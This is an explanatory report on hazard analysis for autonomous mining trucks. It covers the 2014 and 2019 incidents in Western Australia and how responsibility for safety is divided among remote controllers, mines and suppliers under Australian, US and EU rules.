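| Wrong order | People may approach a faulted truck without suspending it, after talking to the control room and checking the mode lights |

The last answer describes a permitted exception that is close to what went wrong in 2019. Staff thought the trucks had a communications fault. Talking to the control room might only have confirmed this mistaken belief, leaving the mode lights as the only useful check.

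The workshop left the column for improvements to this command blank. Taking the 2019 case further would look like this:

- **Unsafe control action.** The controller does not suspend a truck in exception mode before an operator boards it.
- **Hazard.** The truck can move while someone is beside it or on its ladder.
- **Possible mistaken belief.** The controller thinks that the truck has lost its link and cannot move.
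- **Missing information.** The display shows that the truck has stopped but not which vehicle is holding it. (This is an assumption about the display, since DMIRS does not describe it.)
- **Another cause.** The controller sends the command, but a poor link prevents it from reaching the truck.
- **Rule for people.** Nobody approaches until the truck has confirmed that it is suspended and the operator has seen the matching light.
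- **Rule for the software.** The system does not release a truck while someone has an open task to board it.

The first rule does not cover a truck that has lost its link, because the truck cannot confirm anything to the control room. It would need a way for someone to suspend it from a safe distance without using the failed network, and a light to show that it has been suspended.

STPA can find hazards only in the commands its diagram includes. The diagram from the haulage workshop showed an excavator operator creating a loading bay and releasing a truck. It did not include deactivating a crewed vehicle, so the analysts would have had to add that command before they could identify its danger.

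### Comparing four methods

Hassall and colleagues, mostly at the University of Queensland, compared four methods in three case studies: autonomous surface haulage, automated longwall coal mining and remote operation of a coal processing plant. Each case study had a one-day workshop in 2021, where eight or nine people from the industry tried the methods in the same order, spending about 75 minutes on each.

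Besides FMECA and STPA, they tried hazard identification (HAZID), where a group lists unwanted events with their causes and consequences. The fourth method was Strategies Analysis for Enhancing Resilience (SAfER), which examines how people might make decisions in practice, for example by habit, by guessing or by copying others. In the haulage case, SAfER showed that drivers may park in a truck's path because they expect it to stop.

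The team also reviewed the literature, screening more than 600 papers and keeping 20. Different methods did better in different applications. These are the average workshop ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Method | Ease of learning | Overall effectiveness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HAZID | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| FMECA | 3.63 | 3.70 |
| SAfER | 3.50 | 3.96 |
| STPA | 3.25 | 3.83 |

The highest and lowest average effectiveness ratings are only 0.26 points apart, which is too close to show which method is most effective. The ratings also measure opinions, not how many hazards each method found. The team did not collect follow-up surveys from the haulage workshop, so the ratings people gave after trying the methods came from at most 17 attendees and did not cover haul trucks.

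Hassall and colleagues also measured how far people agreed, using a ratio based on Shannon entropy:

agreement ratio = −Σ P ln(P) / ln(5)

P is the share of people who chose each of the five ratings. The ratio is 0 if everyone chooses the same rating and 1 if the answers are spread evenly. If half the group chose 3 and half chose 4, the ratio would be 0.43. People agreed most closely about the effectiveness of STPA, which is one reason the researchers doubt that SAfER's higher average would hold up in a larger study.

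The fixed order may have affected the results. By the time participants reached STPA, they had discussed the same hazards three times, but they were also near the end of a long day. None of the workshops completed the SAfER analysis.

The haulage workshop is also weak evidence that any of these methods can predict a new kind of accident. HAZID, the simplest method, listed failing to suspend a truck before approaching it, but participants may already have known about the 2019 near miss. DMIRS approved its account of that near miss on 24 May 2021, the day before the workshop.

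Hassall and colleagues recommend combining methods and suggest testing a hybrid that would start with a diagram of how people and machines interact. Analysts would then use HAZID for an existing system, or a version of FMECA based on STPA for a new one, followed by a refined SAfER to examine how people might act. For a stopped truck, the diagram should include everyone who can release it and every vehicle whose safety bubble may be keeping it stopped.

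## What is a remote operator responsible for?

Responsibility can mean a task, a legal duty or blame. A controller's tasks include sending trucks to an excavator and answering the trucks' alarms. The employer has a legal duty to make that work safe, and the manufacturer has one to supply a machine that people can use safely. After an accident, people may blame whoever gave the last command, even if others made the decisions that mattered.

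### The collision at an unmarked intersection

On the night of 16 August 2014, a controller at an open pit in Western Australia directed an autonomous truck to turn right and drive round a loop so that an excavator could load it. A water cart was coming the other way. Its driver did not know the truck was about to turn, and tried to avoid it after realising that it was turning. The collision badly damaged the truck and left the driver with minor injuries.

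According to WorkSafe WA's Significant Incident Report No. 226, the intersection and the loop existed in the control system, and someone had released the loop for use, but nobody had marked the intersection on the ground or told drivers what it was for. The water cart's site awareness system could show the truck's path, but the cart's driver was not fully aware of where the truck was going. WorkSafe WA also found that the mine's process for planning and assigning roads in the control system was inadequate.

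The report does not match each decision to a job. At a typical mine, they would divide roughly like this:

| Decision | Who would normally make it | What could have prevented the collision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Draw the loop and release it for use | Planner and builder | Checking the road on the ground first |
| Mark the intersection and tell drivers about it | Site management, through the field crew | Signs and a briefing before the first truck used it |
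| Set the process for opening a new road | Site management | Requiring both of the steps above |
| Decide what the software allows and displays | System supplier, with the mine's settings | Keeping a new road closed until someone in the pit confirms it |
| Send the truck round the loop | Controller | Asking whether the loop was ready and who was nearby |

The controller's order came last, and the controller may have known less about the intersection than anyone who had worked on it. WorkSafe WA does not describe what the controller's screen showed. If it showed the loop as open, the controller had little reason to doubt that. The order would be much harder to defend if the controller knew the intersection was unmarked, or had just heard the water cart's driver call from that road.

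Once the truck began to turn, the controller could probably do nothing. The truck was travelling at about 40 km/h. If the water cart was moving towards it at the same speed from 100 m away (a distance chosen for illustration), they would have met in 4.5 seconds.

The supplier's share of responsibility is less clear. WorkSafe WA lists the truck's speed and response time among the direct causes, but does not find that the truck malfunctioned. A truck that cannot stop for a vehicle at short range may be working as its maker intended. Responsibility then depends on whether the supplier told the mine about that limit and whether the mine planned its roads around it.

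### What the 2015 code asks of each party

Western Australia published its code of practice the year after the collision. The code lists "failure to convert virtual intersection to actual on the ground" among the risks.

The Department of Mines and Petroleum divides responsibilities between system builders, who design, supply and install the technology, and system operators, who use it. The term "system operator" is misleading because most of the operator's tasks belong to a company. They include assessing the site's risks, writing safe procedures, managing changes, training everyone on site and investigating incidents.

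System builders should set performance specifications and provide instructions for operating, maintaining and testing the system. They should also tell the mine what risks remain after all the safeguards and how the system responds, so that the mine can use the response figures in its safety plans. In the 2014 case, the builder was responsible for disclosing the truck's stopping performance, while the mine had to manage the process for opening roads. The code allows the parties to divide the work differently if they define and agree on the roles.

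The code has no equivalent list for controllers. It says a risk assessment needs the knowledge of control room operators, among others. It also tells mines to consider how people respond to alarms and warnings, both when designing the system and when running it. However, it sets no limit on the number of alarms and no minimum time for responding to one.

It gives "overriding an alarm condition" as an example of human error, but many overrides are routine and follow a field worker's check. If that check was wrong, blaming the controller would leave the faulty check uncorrected.

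### How Western Australia treats control rooms away from the mine

The 2015 code does not apply to remote operations centres or remote-controlled machines, though parts of it may be relevant to tele-remote systems that can take autonomous control.

The state's newer law partly fills this gap. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, most of the Work Health and Safety Act 2020 took effect on 31 March 2022, together with its regulations. Western Australia's *Work Health and Safety (Mines) Regulations 2022* (2022) use the term "externally-controlled plant" for any machine whose operator is neither on it nor touching it, which covers autonomous, semi-autonomous and remote-controlled machines.

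Under regulation 5B, a place away from the mine where someone operates these machines is not part of the mining operations. A control room in Perth is therefore legally outside the mine, but regulation 631E still creates duties for the companies involved:

- The mine operator, which is the company in overall control of the mine, must ensure that using the machines there does not put people at risk.
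- If the control room is somewhere else, the business that runs it must ensure that it controls the machines without risk to people at the mine.
- If the control room is at the mine, the mine operator has that duty too.

Each duty applies "so far as is reasonably practicable", which takes account of how serious the risk is and what people know and can do about it. A breach of regulation 631E carries a fine of A$7,000 for an individual or A$35,000 for a company. The Act sets much heavier penalties for serious failures, and its offences include industrial manslaughter.

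If a contractor in Perth ran the control room for a mine 1,000 km away, both the contractor and the mining company would have duties for the same truck. The mining company could not use the contractor's control of the truck as a defence, nor could the contractor use its distance from the accident.

Companies that design, make, import, supply or install machines have separate duties under the regulations. These duties cover operating controls, emergency stops, warning devices and the information that goes with the machine. A supplier that also runs the control room would have both sets of duties.

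Section 28 of the Act gives controllers, as workers, a personal duty to take reasonable care that what they do, or fail to do, does not harm others. They must also follow reasonable instructions. These duties do not make a controller answerable for everything a truck does.

The regulations are less specific about controllers than about some comparable jobs. A mine with a shaft hoist must formally appoint a winding engine driver who meets eligibility requirements. Controllers of autonomous trucks also direct heavy machinery from a distance, but theirs is not a statutory position. When one statutory supervisor replaces another, the outgoing supervisor must give the incoming one a written report, which the mine keeps for two years. This rule covers controllers only if they also hold a supervisor's appointment. The mine's safety management system must cover communication between shifts, but the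 mine decides how.

### Has anyone updated the 2015 code?

There is no sign of a revised code. The regulator updated its web page for the Department of Mines and Petroleum's code in February 2025, but the page still describes the code's aims in terms of the Mines Safety and Inspection Act 1994, which the new law replaced for mine safety. ABLIS, a government directory for businesses, also still lists the code in its entry *Safe Mobile Autonomous Mining in Western Australia Code of Practice*.

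The state's current work on autonomous machines is broader and less formal. The Work Health and Safety Commission's *Minutes* (2025) record a proposal for an information sheet on developing autonomous systems safely in all kinds of workplaces. Officials preferred a document that set out general principles and was easy to update, because the technology is changing so fast. A code would be harder to update, but courts can use an approved code as evidence of what a company should have known.

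The Mining and Petroleum Advisory Committee's *Communique 17 June 2026* (2026) records that the committee endorsed the new road and traffic code. It does not mention a revision of the autonomous mining code, but one could be under way, because the committee also heard about other, unnamed draft codes.

The code's age matters for reporting because its table of reportable events relies on sections of the 1994 Act, while the 2022 regulations have their own definition of a reportable incident. The comparison below leaves out the most serious incidents, which mines must report under the new Act itself.

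| Event | 2015 code | 2022 regulations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A malfunction takes a truck outside its area | Report | Report if control was lost |
| A truck moves without a command | Report | Report |
| A truck fails to stop on command | Report | Report |
| A truck fails to change speed or direction on command | Report | Not listed separately, but report if control was lost |
| A truck fails to start | No report | Not listed |
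| A truck hits a person, vehicle or structure | Report | Depends on the injury, the damage and the harm it could have caused |
| A truck nearly hits an oncoming vehicle | Possibly report | Report if it could have caused serious harm |

The mine must notify the regulator, but it may depend on the controller to notice and record the event. A controller who expects blame for every report has a reason to describe an event as harmless. The 2015 table covers both system malfunctions and operator errors, so a report does not by itself mean the controller did anything wrong.

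### Rules elsewhere

Queensland's *Resources Safety and Health Legislation Amendment Act 2024* added definitions of a "remote operating centre" and a "ROC worker" to the state's mining laws. According to Resources Safety and Health Queensland's *The RSHLA Act 2024*, the changes clarify these workers' role and ensure that a mine's safety and health management system covers the risks of remote operation. The changes took effect on 1 September 2024 and apply to coal mines, other mines and quarries.

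Queensland requires the mine's own safety system to cover the remote centre, which should make it easier to plan for both ends of the radio link together. The advantage of Western Australia's separate duty is that it applies directly to whichever company runs the control room.

According to Queensland Government notes, the bill's first draft added ROC workers to the people with general safety obligations but accidentally left out a broad category that the law already covered. The regulator had used that category to take action over people who were not at the mine. Clean Economy Jobs, Resources and Transport Committee's *Resources Safety and Health Legislation Amendment Bill 2024* recommended restoring the category and keeping the references to ROC workers. In a case like the 2014 collision, a law that covered the controller but not an off-site planner would not cover the person who released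 the road.

New South Wales bases its rules on the hazards vehicles pose. According to a technical guide from the NSW Resources Regulator (2025), mine operators must eliminate risks to workers or, if they cannot, reduce them as far as is reasonably practicable. The state's 2022 regulation lists what operators must consider for mobile machines and roads, and each mine needs a plan to prevent dangerous vehicle interactions. The state also has a guideline on autonomous machines, which the trade magazine MINE dates to September 2020. *NSW worker-protection guideline*, a commentary by the law firm MinterEllison, summarises the state guideline's main message as a ban on automation that increases the risk to workers.

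US federal law puts almost all the responsibility on the company. Since 2024, the Mine Safety and Health Administration has required mine operators to have a written safety program for mobile equipment at surface mines. Under the program, they must identify hazards, train people and consider new safety technology, but the rule has no separate category for off-site controllers. Under the Mine Act of 1977, the government can penalise the mine operator, as well as directors, officers and agents who knowingly break the rules. Ordinary miners face civil penalties only for breaking rules on smoking. A US controller with no supervisory role therefore has much less personal liability under mining law than an Australian one.

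The European Union's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 and applying from January 2027, requires manufacturers to provide for the needs of remote supervisors. An autonomous mobile machine with a remote supervisor must alert that person to dangerous situations that need intervention. It may allow a remote start only if the supervisor has an accurate view of the area, directly or through equipment, and the protective devices are working. None of the Australian provisions described above is as specific about what a remote operator must be able to see.

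### ISO 17757 and its critics

The current edition of ISO 17757 (ISO, 2019) sets safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous machines in earthmoving and mining, on the surface and underground. It covers hardware, software and supporting infrastructure, and gives guidance on safe use throughout the system's life. ISO reviewed the standard in 2024 and kept it unchanged.

Remote control has its own standard, ISO 15817, and comes under ISO 17757 only when it is part of an autonomous system. ISO 17757 therefore does not cover a dozer that is always driven by tele-remote, but it does cover a semi-autonomous dozer, including the first push that the operator makes remotely. Following the standard may help a company show that it took reasonable steps, but does not guarantee that it has met its legal duties.

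Burgess-Limerick and colleagues argue that ISO 17757, the 2015 code and the NSW guideline all pay too little attention to how people and technology work together. They want companies to start considering this when they decide what to buy, and to require a plan from the supplier that covers staffing, the abilities people need, training, the design of screens and controls, safety, and health.

The criticism of the 2015 code is fair. The code has a chapter on training and supervision and mentions human factors as something to consider, but it does not address how much work one person can handle. A mine could therefore follow it closely and still give one controller too many trucks.

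Newer guidance has begun to address hazards in how people and machines interact. *ROVOA* (2025), a NSW Resources Regulator fact sheet on collisions involving autonomous equipment, refers mines to the University of Queensland's study of methods for finding these hazards. This is a modest step, since the fact sheet doesn't require anyone to use those methods.

### Who absorbs the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that a person with little control over an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Elish illustrated how this happens mainly with the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447, but a few case histories can't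 show how often it happens.

Controllers can easily become crumple zones, taking the blame for failures they had limited control over. The log records their commands with a time and a name, while the decision to give one person 25 trucks may appear only in a budget. An investigator working backwards from a collision reaches the controller first. The right response also looks obvious in hindsight, because the investigator knows which of the shift's alarms mattered.

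The argument for giving controllers personal duties is that some failures are their own fault. A controller who restarts a truck without asking for the required field check has chosen to skip it, even if better software might have prevented the restart. Clear duties also protect other people. A field worker approaching a truck must be able to rely on the controller's statement that it is suspended, because the worker can't first check whether the company has staffed the control room properly.

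One road accident supports both arguments. In March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was looking at a phone. The driver had neglected a clear duty, and the company had relied on one person to stay alert through a monotonous task. Federal investigators criticised the driver, but also Uber's poor oversight of its drivers and its failure to deal with automation complacency. Prosecutors charged only the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

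Official reports on autonomous mines fit Elish's pattern less well. WorkSafe WA criticised the mine's process for opening roads and did not list the controller's order among the causes of the 2014 collision. In a 2021 report on the near miss with two stopped trucks, DMIRS told mines to assess the risks wherever staff can manually override safety controls. The NSW Resources Regulator examined organisational factors in the Wilpinjong dozer collision.

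Unions have also resisted blaming individuals. After an autonomous vehicle in Queensland reversed into an excavator, Jason Hill of the Mining and Energy Union told Australia's Mining Monthly that the incident, which followed a communications failure and a system reset, showed "a failure in safety systems".

Public reports rarely cover what happens inside a company after an incident, so these examples don't show that controllers escape blame. A regulator could criticise the mine's road planning while the mine quietly dismissed the controller. Nobody has published figures on how often mines discipline controllers after incidents.

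The legal test of reasonable care allows both arguments, because it depends on what the person could have known and done. It works badly only if investigators apply it to the controller alone. They should also apply it to the planner, the manager and the supplier, who usually had more time to think.

### What a fair assignment needs

It is fair to hold a controller responsible for an outcome only if the controller had a realistic chance to change it. That requires the controller to have information about the danger, enough time and authority to act, and the skill to choose the right action, and to be in a fit state to take it. If any of these was missing, responsibility shifts towards whoever should have provided it.

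Information has to reach controllers before they make a decision. In the 2014 case, the screen would have needed to show that nobody had confirmed the intersection on the ground. Having the data stored in the system is not enough if the controller would have had to search for it while handling other calls.

A mine can check whether controllers have enough time to respond by staging realistic faults during normal shifts and counting how many controllers act before the deadline. If only six in ten respond in time, one controller's failure in a real incident is weak evidence against that person. The mine should then automate the response, slow the trucks or reduce the workload.

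A controller's authority to stop a truck matters most when stopping would reduce production. Under Australia's model safety law, which Western Australia adopted with changes, workers may refuse work that would expose them to a serious and immediate risk. A controller in a city is not at risk, so this right may not cover stopping a truck to protect someone in the pit. The mine's rules should therefore explicitly give controllers that authority.

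Good training depends on the supplier disclosing the system's limits, and it must be updated when the system changes. If a software update changes when a stopped truck can restart, a controller who has not heard about it will make mistakes by following the old rule.

Relief means that another trained person can take over for breaks, during an overload or when the controller is too tired to continue. Controllers should be responsible for reporting when they are unfit or overloaded. The supervisor then has to send help or reduce the number of moving trucks. If nobody is available and the fleet keeps running at the same rate, management is responsible for the decision to accept that risk.

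A controller's job description should list specific actions. Controllers can reasonably be held responsible for stopping a truck when someone reports a person in its path, refusing to restart it without the required check, passing on known hazards, and handing over unresolved alarms. A general duty to "prevent collisions" is too broad, because it makes the controller answerable for roads, software and staffing that other people control.
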